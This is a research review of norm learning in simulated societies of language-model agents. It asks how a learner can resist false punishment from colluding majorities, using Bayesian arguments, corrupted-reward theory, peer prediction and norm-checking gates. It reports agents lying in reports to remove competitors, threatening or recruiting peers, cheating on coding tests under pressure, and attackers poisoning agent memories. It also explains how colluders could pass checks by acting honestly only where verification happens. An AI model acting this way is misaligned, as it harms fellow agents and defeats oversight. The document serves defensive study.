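Language-model agents in simulated populations tended to follow the majority but also leaned towards particular positions, across nine models and one hundred pairs of opposing opinions. Beyond a tipping point, a few adversarial agents could shift a population's opinions, and the shift lasted after those agents stopped. The agents influenced one another through their opinions, without punishment.

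*Indirect tipping* (2026) estimates how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention in a population of language models, such as replacing "Green" with "Red". As the population grows from 100 to 10,000 agents, chance matters less and the tipping point approaches the one predicted by a model of this general kind. In a group as small as A's, chance events could start or end a collapse.

The majority's pull also depends on group size. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* reports that the pull weakened in most models as groups grew, until large groups split into factions. Models with better reasoning could hold a consensus in larger groups, sometimes of more than a thousand agents, so they might also be slower to abandon a bad one. This is consistent with the greater independence of large models on BenchForm, where the questions had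 right answers and agents had less reason to go along with the others.

### What would a fine add?

A fine gives an agent a motive to conform that most of these experiments lacked. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public ballot but reacted strongly to a performance review, so a model that seems independent when nothing is at stake may still give in to fines. But open pressure can backfire, as it did with Check Point's agent and with the auditors in Wang's experiment who received a career offer. It is unclear from the existing results which effect would be stronger.

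On the lake, the seven pressure A openly with fines and messages, but they also set an example by taking 50. If Check Point's finding holds for other models, the example may influence A more than the fines do. An experimenter could test this by adding a control in which the seven take 50 but neither fine A nor send it messages.

Ozer and colleagues told every agent that its previous three attempts had failed and that the team lead had criticised them. This is the closest these experiments come to false punishment, because honest code could not pass all the tests, so an honest attempt would have earned the same criticism. In an earlier study by Ozer and Nti, this kind of criticism was the only form of pressure that increased cheating.

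That result suggests agents become more willing to break a rule when obeying it has brought disapproval. But the disapproval came from one superior, not a majority of peers, and the agents only read about it. It was also aimed at the failed tests, not at honesty. The agents did not receive another task after the lead and the teammate had gone, so it is unclear whether those that cheated would have cheated again.

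## Can a learner spot false punishment from the feedback alone?

A learner can't spot false punishment from the feedback alone, at least when most of the feedback may be false. An honest majority that corrects a violation can leave the same record as a colluding majority that punishes correct behaviour. To tell them apart, the learner has to know something that isn't in the record, such as how many peers might be colluding or what one trustworthy source thinks.

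### Two lakes, one record

Suppose A doesn't know whether it is on the ordinary lake, where the limit is 30 fish, or on the lake overrun by an invasive fish, where each boat must take at least 50. A takes 30. Seven of its ten peers fine it and three defend it.

A sees seven fines and three defences on the overrun lake if the seven are honest and the three are colluders, and on the ordinary lake if those roles are swapped. Any rule that bases its verdict on this record therefore gives the same verdict on both lakes and is wrong on one of them. More rounds don't help as long as the colluders keep to their roles. If honest peers sometimes make mistakes, colluders can imitate those too.

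Following the majority works if A knows that fewer than half of its peers collude. Statisticians call this limit a breakdown point, the share of false data at which liars can move an estimate as far as they like. Suppose A asks its ten peers for the catch limit and averages their answers. One liar can ruin the average, since nine answers of 30 and one of 3,000 give 327. The median, the middle value of the sorted answers, stays at 30 whatever four liars answer, but six liars who all answer 500 move it to 500. The median's breakdown point is one half, the highest possible for any estimator that rises by the same amount as the answers when they all rise equally. This condition excludes rules such as always answering 30, which liars can't influence because the rule ignores the data.

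Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, states that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each voter is right more than half of the time and votes independently. Seven peers who agreed on their answer beforehand are not voting independently, so A cannot rely on the theorem to trust their majority.

Majority voting can work well against a lone adversary. *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, adds one to a group of language-model agents that share a fishery. Without formal rules, the fish ran out within two or three rounds despite social pressure. When a majority vote could immediately return an offender's catch to the pool, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families, with eight runs. Expelling the adversary or delaying the return worked less well.

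The honest agents win the vote when the group has only one adversary. But if seven of A's ten peers colluded, the same vote would confiscate A's 30 fish and put them back where the seven can catch them. The mechanism works because it doesn't depend on the offender's willingness to listen, which also means A could not escape a false verdict by arguing against it.

### How much suspicion is enough?

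The two lakes show that A can't be certain, but the feedback may still be useful. If colluding majorities are rare, A should usually believe the majority. Bayes' theorem shows how rare they have to be.

Suppose A starts with a 5 per cent probability that its catch was wrong. Honest peers punish a violation with probability 0.8 and a correct act with probability 0.1. If all ten judge independently, the probability that these seven punish A and the other three do not is

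0.8⁷ × 0.2³ = 0.00168 if the catch was wrong

0.1⁷ × 0.9³ = 0.0000000729 if it was correct

The fines are therefore about 23,000 times as likely if A did wrong as if it did not. The prior odds were 1 to 19, so the new odds are about 1,211 to 1. A should be 99.9 per cent sure that it did wrong.

Now suppose A also allows a 1 per cent chance that these seven are a bloc that punishes it whatever it does. The other three still judge honestly. There are four possible explanations of what A sees:

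| Explanation | Prior probability | Probability of this feedback | Product, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong catch, no bloc | 0.0495 | 0.00168 | 83.0 |
| Correct catch, no bloc | 0.9405 | 0.0000000729 | 0.07 |
| Wrong catch, bloc | 0.0005 | 0.2³ = 0.008 | 4.0 |
| Correct catch, bloc | 0.0095 | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 6,925.5 |

The probability that the catch was wrong is the share of the total that comes from the two rows with a wrong catch:

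(83.0 + 4.0) / 7,012.6 = 0.012

or about 1.2 per cent. A is now more confident in its catch than before anyone fined it, because it attributes the fines to the bloc and takes the other three peers' refusal to punish it as a sign that it did nothing wrong. Such a small suspicion has such a large effect because seven honest peers would almost never all make the same mistake. A has to choose between a violation and a pact, and a pact fits better. Even a suspicion of about 1 in 8,000 would bring the probability of a violation down to one half.

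This protection also stops the seven from correcting A when they are sincere. If they are sincere and A is on the overrun lake, it sees the same record, arrives at the same 1.2 per cent and goes on taking 30. Only the other three peers can correct it. If one of them also fines A, the probability of a violation rises to 31 per cent. With two it is 94 per cent, and with all three 99.8 per cent. The decision in effect depends on the three peers A doesn't suspect, so colluders could win by recruiting two of them.

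The result also depends on whom A suspects. The 1 per cent was the probability A gave to a pact among these particular seven. If A only suspects a pact among some group of seven, it must spread the 1 per cent over the 120 possible groups, and the same feedback leaves it 59 per cent sure that it did wrong. A can't learn from the feedback which of these suspicions was reasonable to start with.

### When rewards themselves are false

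Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a more general version of the two-lakes argument. Their agent should maximise a true reward but observes a reward that a faulty sensor, a software bug or a misled supervisor may have distorted. Let R(s) be the true reward in situation s, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let C be the distortion, so that the agent observes C(R(s)). For every such world there is a mirror world in which the true reward is 1 − R(s) and the distortion is C′(x) = C(1 − x). In the mirror world the agent observes

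C′(1 − R(s)) = C(R(s))

which is exactly what it observed before. It therefore acts in the same way in both worlds, and whatever true reward it gains in one, it misses in the other.

Suppose a correct catch on either lake has a true reward of 1 and a wrong catch has 0. An agent that takes 30 for ten rounds earns 10 on the ordinary lake and nothing on the overrun one. An agent that tosses a coin each round earns about 5 on either. Everitt and colleagues show that if any reward and any distortion are possible, no agent's worst-case loss can be less than half that of the worst possible agent. The coin-tosser already reaches that limit on these lakes, so A can't improve its worst case by studying the fines.

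Limiting the number of false readings doesn't solve the problem if each action has only one source of feedback. Suppose A can choose among ten catch sizes with true rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and learns about each size only by trying it. Two false readings are enough to mislead it, one that makes the worst size look best and one that makes the best size look worst. A then settles on the worst size and loses 0.9 per round indefinitely. Everitt and colleagues prove that this can happen even to a Bayesian agent that knows rewards may be false and treats them only as evidence.

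The solution is to let several sources report on each action. The agent can then learn the true reward if every action has at least one source that is known to be safe, or if more than 2q sources report on it and at most q of them are corrupt. With seven possible colluders, A would need at least 15 sources to meet the second condition. The colluders would then be a minority, so if a majority colludes, A needs a source known to be safe for every action.

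In the paper, a source is a situation from which the agent observes a reward, such as a room with a working sensor. Peers with motives of their own are a harder case, because the proof assumes that uncorrupted sources never disagree. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that has no safe source and chooses at random among the actions with high observed rewards, so that one false reading can't completely determine its choice. This limits the damage if good actions greatly outnumber corrupted ones, but it would help little if the agent had to choose between 30 and 50.

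### A few answers from an honest source

If A needs a trusted source, how often must it ask? *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies datasets in which only a fraction α of the points is genuine and the rest may be anything, even points chosen by an adversary. When α is one half or less, an algorithm can't single out the right answer, but it can often produce a short list that contains a good one.

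False data that resemble the genuine data can distort the answer only slightly, while false data that differ a lot form a separate cluster. If 30 per cent of the data are genuine, there is room for at most three separate clusters of that size. The learner can then use a few carefully checked data points to choose between the candidate answers from these clusters. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of checked points needed to grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

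Such a list doesn't help with a yes-or-no question. A already knows that a catch of 30 is either right or wrong, and one honest answer from the operator would settle which, without any feedback from peers. The method becomes useful when A has a lot to learn. Suppose it has to find out which of 68 candidate rules are in force, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner did. Feedback from peers might narrow the 2^68 possible combinations down to three complete sets of rules. Two answers from the operator about rules that differ between the sets could then identify the right one.

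Colluders might respond with a set of 68 rules in which only the rule about small catches is false. If A asked the operator about one rule at random, it would miss the false one 67 times out of 68. A limit on the average error would not help either, since the false set is nearly correct on average. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) raises a related problem. Earlier algorithms produced inaccurate lists, so a learner that used verified data to choose from such a list inherited its errors.

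A catch limit is a threshold. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) shows that a learner with some verified data can still find an approximately correct threshold when most of the people who label its examples are adversaries and the others make random mistakes.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) comes closest to the problem of judging peers. A manager wants to find the best items in a large collection and asks many people to rate a few each. Most raters may be colluders who know exactly how the honest ones behave. The manager also rates some items personally. Without these ratings, colluders could copy the honest raters' pattern of ratings but apply it to shuffled items, and nobody could tell the two groups apart.

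The algorithm looks for large groups of raters with similar tastes and keeps the groups that agree with the manager. The number of items the manager must rate does not grow with the number of raters or items. Raters have more work to do than the manager, and the number of ratings per rater that guarantees the result rises eightfold when the honest share falls from 60 to 30 per cent.

This result depends on two conditions that don't hold on A's lake. The manager must assign items at random, but the seven choose to fine A. Honest raters must also make independent mistakes, which they don't when they all rely on the same faulty counter. Steinhardt and colleagues also have the manager rate items only after everyone else has finished, so that colluders can't adapt to the manager's choices. If the seven knew which catches the operator was going to check, they could judge those honestly and lie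 about the rest.

### Reputation

A could also keep a score for each peer and trust those who have been right before. A simple score is

(1 + correct reports) / (2 + all reports)

Suppose the seven colluders judge every catch correctly for 50 rounds, while the three honest peers make ten mistakes each. Each colluder then scores 51/52, or 0.98, and each honest peer scores 41/52, or 0.79. If A treats these scores as the probability that each peer is right and combines the reports as independent evidence, one colluder counts for as much as three honest peers. When the colluders then start to lie, their reputation gives their seven-to-three majority the weight of seven to one.

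On the BenchForm benchmark, GPT-4o followed wrong peers more often if they had answered earlier questions correctly. Once the seven start lying, the score falls slowly, taking 50 confirmed lies to reach one half. A could give more weight to recent reports, but then an honest peer would get a low score after a few mistakes.

A also needs a way to tell which reports were correct. If it scores peers by how often they agree with the majority, the seven will score very well and the three honest peers will score badly. Questions with known answers are a better test, but colluders can answer those honestly if they recognise them. Checks by a trusted source work best when they cover the disputed act itself. The seven all made the same claim about A's catch, so one check of that catch would expose all of them.

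### Paying peers to be honest

Peer prediction is a family of methods that reward people for their reports when nobody can check the truth. The simplest version gives a person one point if their report matches that of another person chosen at random. If everyone else is honest, each person does best by being honest too, because their own observation is their best guide to what others saw.

Collusion can pay too. Suppose A's catch complies with the limit and honest peers report it correctly with probability 0.9. A colluder that reports a violation is paired with another colluder in six cases out of nine. Its expected payment is

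6/9 + 3/9 × 0.1 = 0.70

A pact member that broke the pact and reported the truth would earn 3/9 × 0.9 = 0.30. An honest peer earns 2/9 × 0.9 = 0.20 for reporting what it saw, but would earn 7/9 + 2/9 × 0.1 = 0.80 for reporting a violation. Payments intended to encourage honesty therefore reward the seven for keeping to the pact and the other three for joining it. Once everyone reports a violation, nobody gains by being the first to stop, so the situation is an equilibrium. Honest reporting by everyone is also an equilibrium.

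More elaborate schemes take the rate at which two peers agree about the same act and subtract the rate at which they agree about different acts. A group that calls everything a violation then earns nothing, since its members agree just as often about unrelated acts. But the seven can agree to report a violation for every small catch and none for large ones. Their reports then vary from act to act and still match, so the scheme can't distinguish collusion from honest agreement. Steinhardt and colleagues extend their method to peer prediction, including peer grading in online courses, where students may collude to raise their grades. There too, the manager's own ratings determine which group to trust.

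### What people read into a punishment

People usually treat punishment as a signal to interpret, which gives them a chance to ask whether the punisher is sincere. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys the same message.

Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, modelled observers as using Bayesian inference to jointly infer how wrong an act was and whether the punisher is selfish, biased against the target or concerned with justice. In their first experiment, 358 people read about invented societies in which an authority catches someone doing something unfamiliar, such as "daxing", and punishes them harshly, mildly or not at all.

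Punishment made an act seem considerably more wrong to participants who knew nothing about the act and believed that the authority cared about justice. The effect shrank by nearly half when participants were told that the authority didn't care much about justice, and by more than three-quarters when they had learned that the act was harmless. In a second experiment, people learned more from punishment by the target's ally than from punishment by a competitor.

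On the researchers' scale, the difference between punishing and not punishing was 1.28 when the act was unfamiliar and the authority was just, about 0.70 when the authority cared little about justice, and about 0.28 when the act was harmless.

Repetition did not overcome this resistance. In another experiment, participants saw the authority punish the same act harshly on four days in a row. On a seven-point scale, those who had first learned the act was harmless still rated it about two points less wrong than those who had learned it was harmful. They also came to see the authority as less just. A learner of this kind would resist the seven on the lake if it was already sure of the limit, but it would resist an honest authority just as firmly if its first lesson had been false. Radkani and colleagues studied a single authority in hypothetical stories and told participants what the authority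 was like, whereas A would have to find that out for itself.

Information about the norm can also change how people respond to punishment. In *Deviant or Wrong?* (Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao, 2021), 418 people played a game in which an investor could send a trustee 4 or 8 tokens. The experimenter tripled the amount, and the investor could ask for at least half of it back. In some versions, a trustee who refused lost 5 tokens. Returning half meant giving up 6 or 12 tokens, so trustees still ended up with more if they kept everything, and the fine worked mainly as a message. Some trustees also learned what most people in an earlier session had thought was right, or what most had done.

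| What accompanied the request | Returned after 4 tokens | Returned after 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.7% | 36.5% |
| Fine | 34.4% | 36.8% |
| What most thought right | 23.7% | 30.5% |
| What most did | 23.3% | 30.9% |
| Fine and what most thought right | 42.7% | 31.6% |
| Fine and what most did | 32.1% | 22.2% |

Only two of these combinations differed significantly from a bare request. At low stakes, a fine raised returns when trustees also knew that most people thought it right to return half. At high stakes, a fine lowered returns when trustees knew only what most people had done. Bicchieri and colleagues suspect that these trustees thought the information came from people who had received less money, and saw the fine as unjustified.

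The experiment shows that people give more weight to a fine when they believe a shared norm supports it. The information about norms was true and always favoured the punisher, so the result does not show that such information protects anyone from false punishment. Colluders could also cite a norm truthfully. If the seven told A that most boats on the lake disapprove of small catches, they would be describing their own pact accurately, but A would learn nothing about the operator's limit.

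## How does a norm checker keep false punishment from being learned?

A norm checker compares A's catch of 30 with the operator's limit to determine whether it was a violation, regardless of how many peers complain. The verification gate then uses the result to determine whether a punishment may change A's memory, reward or weights.

### The gate step by step

1. Before anyone reacts, A's software logs the act and its context: the size of the catch, the place, the date and the limit in force. It takes these from the environment, because accusers could misreport them.
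2. A peer punishes A. The software logs who did it, what it cost A and what reason the peer gave.
3. The norm checker compares the logged act with the reference norm.
4. If the checker confirms a violation, A learns from the punishment in the usual way.
5. Otherwise, A learns nothing about the act. It records only that this peer punished an act that the checker found compliant.

The context matters because the reference norm allows a catch of 30 in most of the lake but not in the northern bay during spawning.

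In A's memory, steps 4 and 5 differ only in wording. A language model that reads "Small catches get you fined" will probably catch more, because that is a lesson about catches, whereas "Seven agents fined a catch that the limit allows" describes what those agents did. If A learns through a reward term or its weights, the software leaves the rejected fine out of the training data.

A still loses the 21 points. If it trains on its raw reward, it will learn from the false punishment anyway, so the software has to add the 21 points back before training. A can keep a separate forecast that the seven will fine the next small catch too, and it may decide to take 50 while they are around. The gate allows this and is meant only to stop A from taking 50 after they have left.

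When a designer can state the norm, telling the agent is better than having it learn from punishment. GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well in NormGym when Li and colleagues told it the norm. But punishment is still useful when a checker, such as a person in the operator's office, can judge a case without having written down every rule. It also helps when checks take a lot of work, because it reduces the number needed. If peers punish 50 of A's 1,000 catches, the checker has to examine only those 50, and honest peers will have pointed it to the ones most likely to be wrong.

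### How much gets through?

Suppose peers issue 1,000 punishments, of which 700 are false. The checker confirms 90 per cent of true violations and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of correct acts. The gate then admits

0.90 × 300 = 270 true punishments

0.05 × 700 = 35 false punishments

The false share falls from 70 per cent to about 11 per cent (35/305). A loses 30 of the 300 true corrections, while an agent that ignored everyone would lose them all.

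This gate passes 90 per cent of correct punishments and 5 per cent of false ones, so it divides the odds that a punishment is false by 18, whatever those odds were. Colluders who persist can therefore still corrupt what A learns from. If 95 per cent of punishments are false, the gate cuts the odds from 19 to 1 to about even, and about half of the punishments A learns from are false. If A never breaks the norm, the gate still blocks 19 in 20 punishments, but all those that get through are false.

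The gate also rejects 695 punishments, including the 30 true ones, so about 4 per cent of the entries in A's record of unfair punishers are wrong. This is a reason to keep the full log, because A can run the old cases through the checker again if someone later corrects it.

The error rates in this example are invented. Ye and Steinhardt provide some real ones from comparing GPT-5 mini, the model that identified violators in their simulations, with the more expensive GPT-5.4. The table treats GPT-5.4's judgments as correct and applies GPT-5 mini's error rates to the same 1,000 punishments.

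| Checker | True violations confirmed | Correct acts wrongly confirmed | True punishments admitted | False punishments admitted | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 5% | 270 | 35 | 11% |
| Social media market | 76% | 3% | 227 | 21 | 9% |
| Fishing lake | 76% | 6% | 227 | 39 | 15% |
| Chatbot contest | 80% | 18% | 240 | 124 | 34% |

The chatbot contest may have been harder to judge because its norms include broad duties, such as being helpful and accurate, which are more difficult to check than a catch limit. These figures are only a rough guide because the two models judged whole agents rather than single acts, and GPT-5 mini could read the agents' private reasoning, which a checker in ordinary use probably could not.

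### Reject, discount or wait

A hard gate treats every verdict as final. A confidence-weighted update instead weights each punishment by the checker's probability that the act was a violation. The effect depends on where this weight is applied. Suppose the checker assigns a 5 per cent probability that A's catch was a violation, and A keeps the running average v from the earlier example with ten peers. If A uses the weight only to shrink its learning step from 0.1 to 0.005, it still gives in, but after 220 rounds instead of 11.

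A does better by applying the weight inside the average. The seven fines then count as 7 × 0.05 = 0.35 of a peer, against three peers who didn't fine A. The average feedback is 3/3.35 = 0.90, and v stays close to that however long the fines continue. With the same weights, the classifier that Vinitsky and colleagues trained would put the probability of punishment for a small catch at 0.10 instead of 0.7. This is below the 0.5 threshold, so bystanders would lose by joining in.

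Quarantine means storing a punishment without learning from it until more evidence arrives. Suppose A waits for a second checker with the same error rates and learns only if both confirm the violation. If the checkers make mistakes independently, A learns from 243 true punishments and about two false ones. A loses 57 corrections, compared with 30 with one checker, and may keep breaking the norm while a case is pending. Running the same model twice would help much less, because it would tend to repeat its mistakes.

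The best gate probably depends on where the lesson would be stored. A can accept a note in its memory provisionally because the note is easy to delete, but it should wait longer before accepting a change to its weights, which is hard to undo.

Research on agents' memories offers some evidence about these choices, although it mostly concerns lessons from tasks rather than punishment. Here too, a checker can do damage either by admitting an unsupported memory, which can give an agent a false premise, or by rejecting a supported one, which can deprive it of useful information (*Memory Is a Derivation*, 2026).

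*MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared a one-off filter with labels that stay attached to each memory. After every task, a model scores the agent's work on four criteria, including whether the evidence supports it and whether it would generalise. A lesson becomes active only if its quality is rated at least 0.70, with confidence of at least 0.60 in that rating. The system rejects other lessons, holds them provisionally or keeps them as warnings. It uses the ratings again when it retrieves lessons or resolves conflicts between them. This worked better than filtering alone in all 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks. A could likewise store the checker's confidence with each fine instead of discarding it after the verdict.

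*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to false feedback, because an attacker plants misleading notes in the agents' memories. One gate rejects each new note, quarantines it, marks it as unverified or admits it. Further gates control whether agents can retrieve or share a note. In a test where agents chose actions in simulated apps, the full set of gates raised the rate of successful defence to 88.4 per cent, from 65.0 per cent with a filter at retrieval only. The rate at which retrieved notes did damage fell from 21.6 to 0.1 per cent.

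This suggests that stopping a false lesson before A stores it is better than filtering it out when A is about to act. But the attacker controlled only one or a few agents. The guard also used the benchmark's reference answers to learn whether the task had succeeded, and adjusted its trust in each note accordingly. On the lake, only the operator could supply comparable information.

### Checking reports before acting on them

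Ye and Steinhardt tested a checker against accusers who lie, using a social media market, a chatbot contest and a fishing lake. In the market, 16 to 64 agents advertise products, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourite post. In the contest, pairs of agents answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the winner. On the lake, each agent can take up to 100 fish per round, and the fishery collapses if fewer than 100 remain. The market's norms come from Meta's advertising rules, and the contest's norms come from OpenAI's usage policies. A run lasts up to 15 rounds, and an agent that the mechanism removes earns nothing more.

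When any report led to removal, one bad actor explained its reports by writing that "it's always good to eliminate competition." A few bad actors tried to recruit other agents to report a third agent, or threatened to report a competitor themselves. In the social media market, agents fine-tuned on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code filed more false reports than agents fine-tuned on 10,000.

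Ye and Steinhardt then added a checker, Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough to run on every report with little compute. It receives the norms, the accused agent's public actions from the last three rounds and the accuser's reason. It outputs 0, 0.5 or 1, and only a 1 leads to removal. This mechanism, called Checked, has two weaknesses. Every report requires a check, and an accuser whose report fails can try again next round without penalty.

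Backfire, a harsher version, removes the accuser when the checker rejects a report. It would penalise accusers in 695 of the 1,000 punishments above, including 30 in which the accuser had told the truth.

RepVote keeps a reputation for each accuser instead. After v confirmed and f rejected reports, the reputation is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

which starts at 2/3. Each report adds the accuser's reputation to a running total against the accused, and the checker looks at the case only when the total reaches 2/3. A patient liar can exploit this by mixing true reports with false ones. Of 300 reports, 100 can be false without pushing the liar's reputation below its starting value. EscRepVote closes most of this loophole by making each rejected report count more than the last: the first counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9. The same liar can then afford only nine false reports.

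This table scores each mechanism by how many violators it removed relative to how many compliant agents it removed. Random removal scores 1, and higher is better. "Fine-tuned" agents were trained on bad advice and insecure code, while "instructed" agents were prompted to use reports to get rid of competitors.

| Mechanism | Market, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Lake, fine-tuned | Market, instructed | Chatbots, instructed | Lake, instructed |
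|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

In Ye and Steinhardt's figures, checking helped in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad actor. The other, the lake with instructed agents, was a tie in which both mechanisms did slightly worse than chance, although they write that checking helped in all 12. Backfire did very well against agents that lied constantly, but it did worse than chance in the chatbot contest with fine-tuned agents because it also removed good agents for honest mistakes. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. It used less of the checker's computation than Checked in eight combinations,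 and its use ranged from 63 to 171 per cent of Checked's.

EscRepVote also reacts faster than the simple reputation score from the lake. A colluder with 50 correct reports falls to one half or lower after six confirmed lies instead of 50. The seven can't raise one another's reputations, because reputation depends on the checker's verdicts, not on agreement among peers. But even at a reputation of 0.45 each, their combined weight is 3.1, well above the 2/3 that triggers a check. Reputation therefore saves some checks against a majority, but A's protection still depends on the checker.

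All of these mechanisms control who is penalised, not what an agent learns. Turning Checked into a verification gate would mean keeping the checker and replacing removal with an update to the accused agent. The results might not carry over to that design. The bad actors were never a majority, and Ye and Steinhardt report error rates for the judge that scored their experiments but not for the small checker used against the liars.

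### Letting peers in without copying them

A check can also come later, between what an agent knows about its peers and what it does. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) applies one to simulated pedestrians that run on language models. Before breaking a traffic rule, a pedestrian scores five things from 1 to 100: the risk of getting caught, how far its peers comply, what others would think right, the benefit of breaking the rule, and legitimacy. Breaking a rule is legitimate if obeying it would cause real harm, the violation is as small as possible and no lawful alternative would work. If the legitimacy score is below the pedestrian's threshold, it must comply, however many others are breaking the rule. The threshold depends on the pedestrian's personality and is higher for cautious ones.

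In the peer-pressure scenario, two commuters who are 15 minutes late reach a red light just after scripted pedestrians have crossed against it. With GPT-4o, PAVE commuters with the gate jaywalked 4 per cent of the time. When Yehia and colleagues removed only the gate, the figure rose to 39 per cent. Ordinary generative agents, without any of PAVE's modules, jaywalked 58 per cent of the time. The commuters with the gate saw the same jaywalkers as the others, but being late didn't count as a legitimate reason to follow them.

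Agents that never broke a rule would do just as well on this test, but Yehia and colleagues also ran a scenario in which a café fire gave agents a good reason to break one. PAVE agents crossed against the red light to escape 81 per cent of the time, and broke unrelated rules only 2 per cent of the time (21 per cent without the gate). When traffic officers told them to hold back, they obeyed 94 per cent of the time. The next day, with the fire out, violations at the crossing returned to their usual low level.

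In the lake example, PAVE would let A notice that the seven take 50. Their fines would raise A's estimate of what it could gain by joining them, but avoiding a loss of 21 points would probably not count as a necessity, so A would go on taking 30.

The test is limited evidence about false punishment because the scripted pedestrians only set an example and didn't punish anyone. It also covered only two commuters at one crossing, with five runs per condition. The "hard" gate is an instruction in a prompt, so it holds only as far as the model obeys it, and the same model supplies the legitimacy score. Ordinary code that compared the score with the threshold would enforce the threshold more reliably.

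PAVE's gate also controls what an agent does rather than what it learns. Its designers wrote the traffic rules by hand, and an agent's record of peer behaviour covers only the current scene, so bad examples have little chance to accumulate. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether spending weeks among jaywalkers would change what an agent thinks the rule is.

### Checking a norm before adopting it

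Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, check a norm before an agent adopts it. When an agent hears or observes something that sounds like a norm, the agent stores it as inactive. A language model then checks whether the norm matches the conversation or thought it came from, whether it is new, whether the agent has correctly classified it as something people usually do or something they ought to do, and whether it is consistent with the norms the agent already holds. The norm becomes active only if it passes all four checks. Otherwise, it stays in storage and doesn't affect what the agent does.

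The experiment placed ten agents in a simulated town for two days and focused on its café. Three were campaigners, who began with their own norms and tried to spread them. When Carlos, a habitual smoker, smoked indoors, another customer scolded him. He did it again 12 minutes later, and a campaigner scolded him. Within minutes, "no smoking indoors" had passed the four checks. The next day Carlos followed the norm and reminded someone else of it. By then all ten agents had adopted it, as happened in all five runs.

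None of the four questions is about whether the norm is correct. If the seven tell A that small catches let the group down, A can extract a norm that matches what they said, is new to A and is properly classified. Only the last question can keep that norm out, and only if A already holds the operator's limit and the model detects the conflict. An agent that meets the colluders first would adopt their norm, and the same check could then reject the operator's limit when the agent hears of it later.

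The spread of tipping shows how much a norm's adoption depends on who campaigns. Five agents began in favour of tipping and five against, but two of the three campaigners were in favour, and tipping became the norm in all five runs. Human evaluators gave the adoption check 5.14 out of 7, one of the lowest scores for any part of the system, partly because the agents rated almost every norm as highly important. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that harmful norms could emerge among such agents, citing the experiment by Abbink and colleagues, and leave preventing them to future work.

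### Has anyone tested the gate on a learner?

No published experiment appears to have placed a compliant learner among colluders and compared what it learned with and without the norm checker. In the nearest comparisons, Ye and Steinhardt switched a checker on and off, but no agent learned from the reports, and Yehia and colleagues removed a gate that filtered imitation rather than punishment.

Experiments in which agents do learn norms have no such checker. The newcomers that Muralidharan and colleagues introduced had no instruction to punish anyone. In *Normative Modules*, agents criticise one another for harvesting the wrong fruit, and this criticism could easily serve as false punishment. But a hostile majority would also influence which institution the learner trusts.

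NormGym comes closest to a suitable setting. Li and colleagues used it to test whether a majority's example alone can mislead a model. For each of the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly, they made all the other agents share an unrelated habit that drew no sanctions. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it still scored 100 per cent on six of the eight norms. Teaching such a model a false norm may therefore require false sanctions, not just a common habit.

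An experimenter could add false sanctions to NormGym and use the environment's own test of each move as the norm checker, adding errors to the checker at any chosen rate.

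## When does a norm checker fail or block a needed correction?

A norm checker can confirm a false punishment, so that the learner picks up a wrong lesson, or reject a true correction, so that the learner keeps breaking a norm. Making the checker slower to confirm violations reduces the first kind of mistake but increases the second. False confirmations come from misjudging a case, but a checker can block a needed correction even when it applies its reference norm correctly, if that norm is outdated or incomplete.

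### How a false punishment gets confirmed

The rule "at most 30 fish per round" leaves little to interpret. If the operator had instead asked each boat to do its fair share, the seven could argue that a boat that brings in 30 fish while others bring in 50 isn't doing its share, and a checker that accepted this reading would confirm every fine. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a model applying a rubric has to settle on one meaning of a contested term such as "legitimate viewpoints", even though different political traditions understand it differently.

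*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) measured how often such readings diverge. Five models judged whether responses complied with 56 written rules for AI behaviour. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the test cases. Guidance on interpretation reduced the disagreement. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), longer definitions reduced disagreement by a factor of up to 57. However, checkers can agree with each other and still not read the norm as the operator meant it. A designer could test the wording beforehand by asking people with different interests which concrete actions comply, since *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) defines the relevant kind of ambiguity as disagreement on that question.

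A checker can also lack context. Suppose a storm keeps A in harbour for a round, and the operator allows A to take 60 fish in the next. If the seven report the catch and the checker's input leaves out the permission, the checker will confirm a violation. Ye and Steinhardt's checker received only the accused agent's last three rounds, so it would have missed any older permission.

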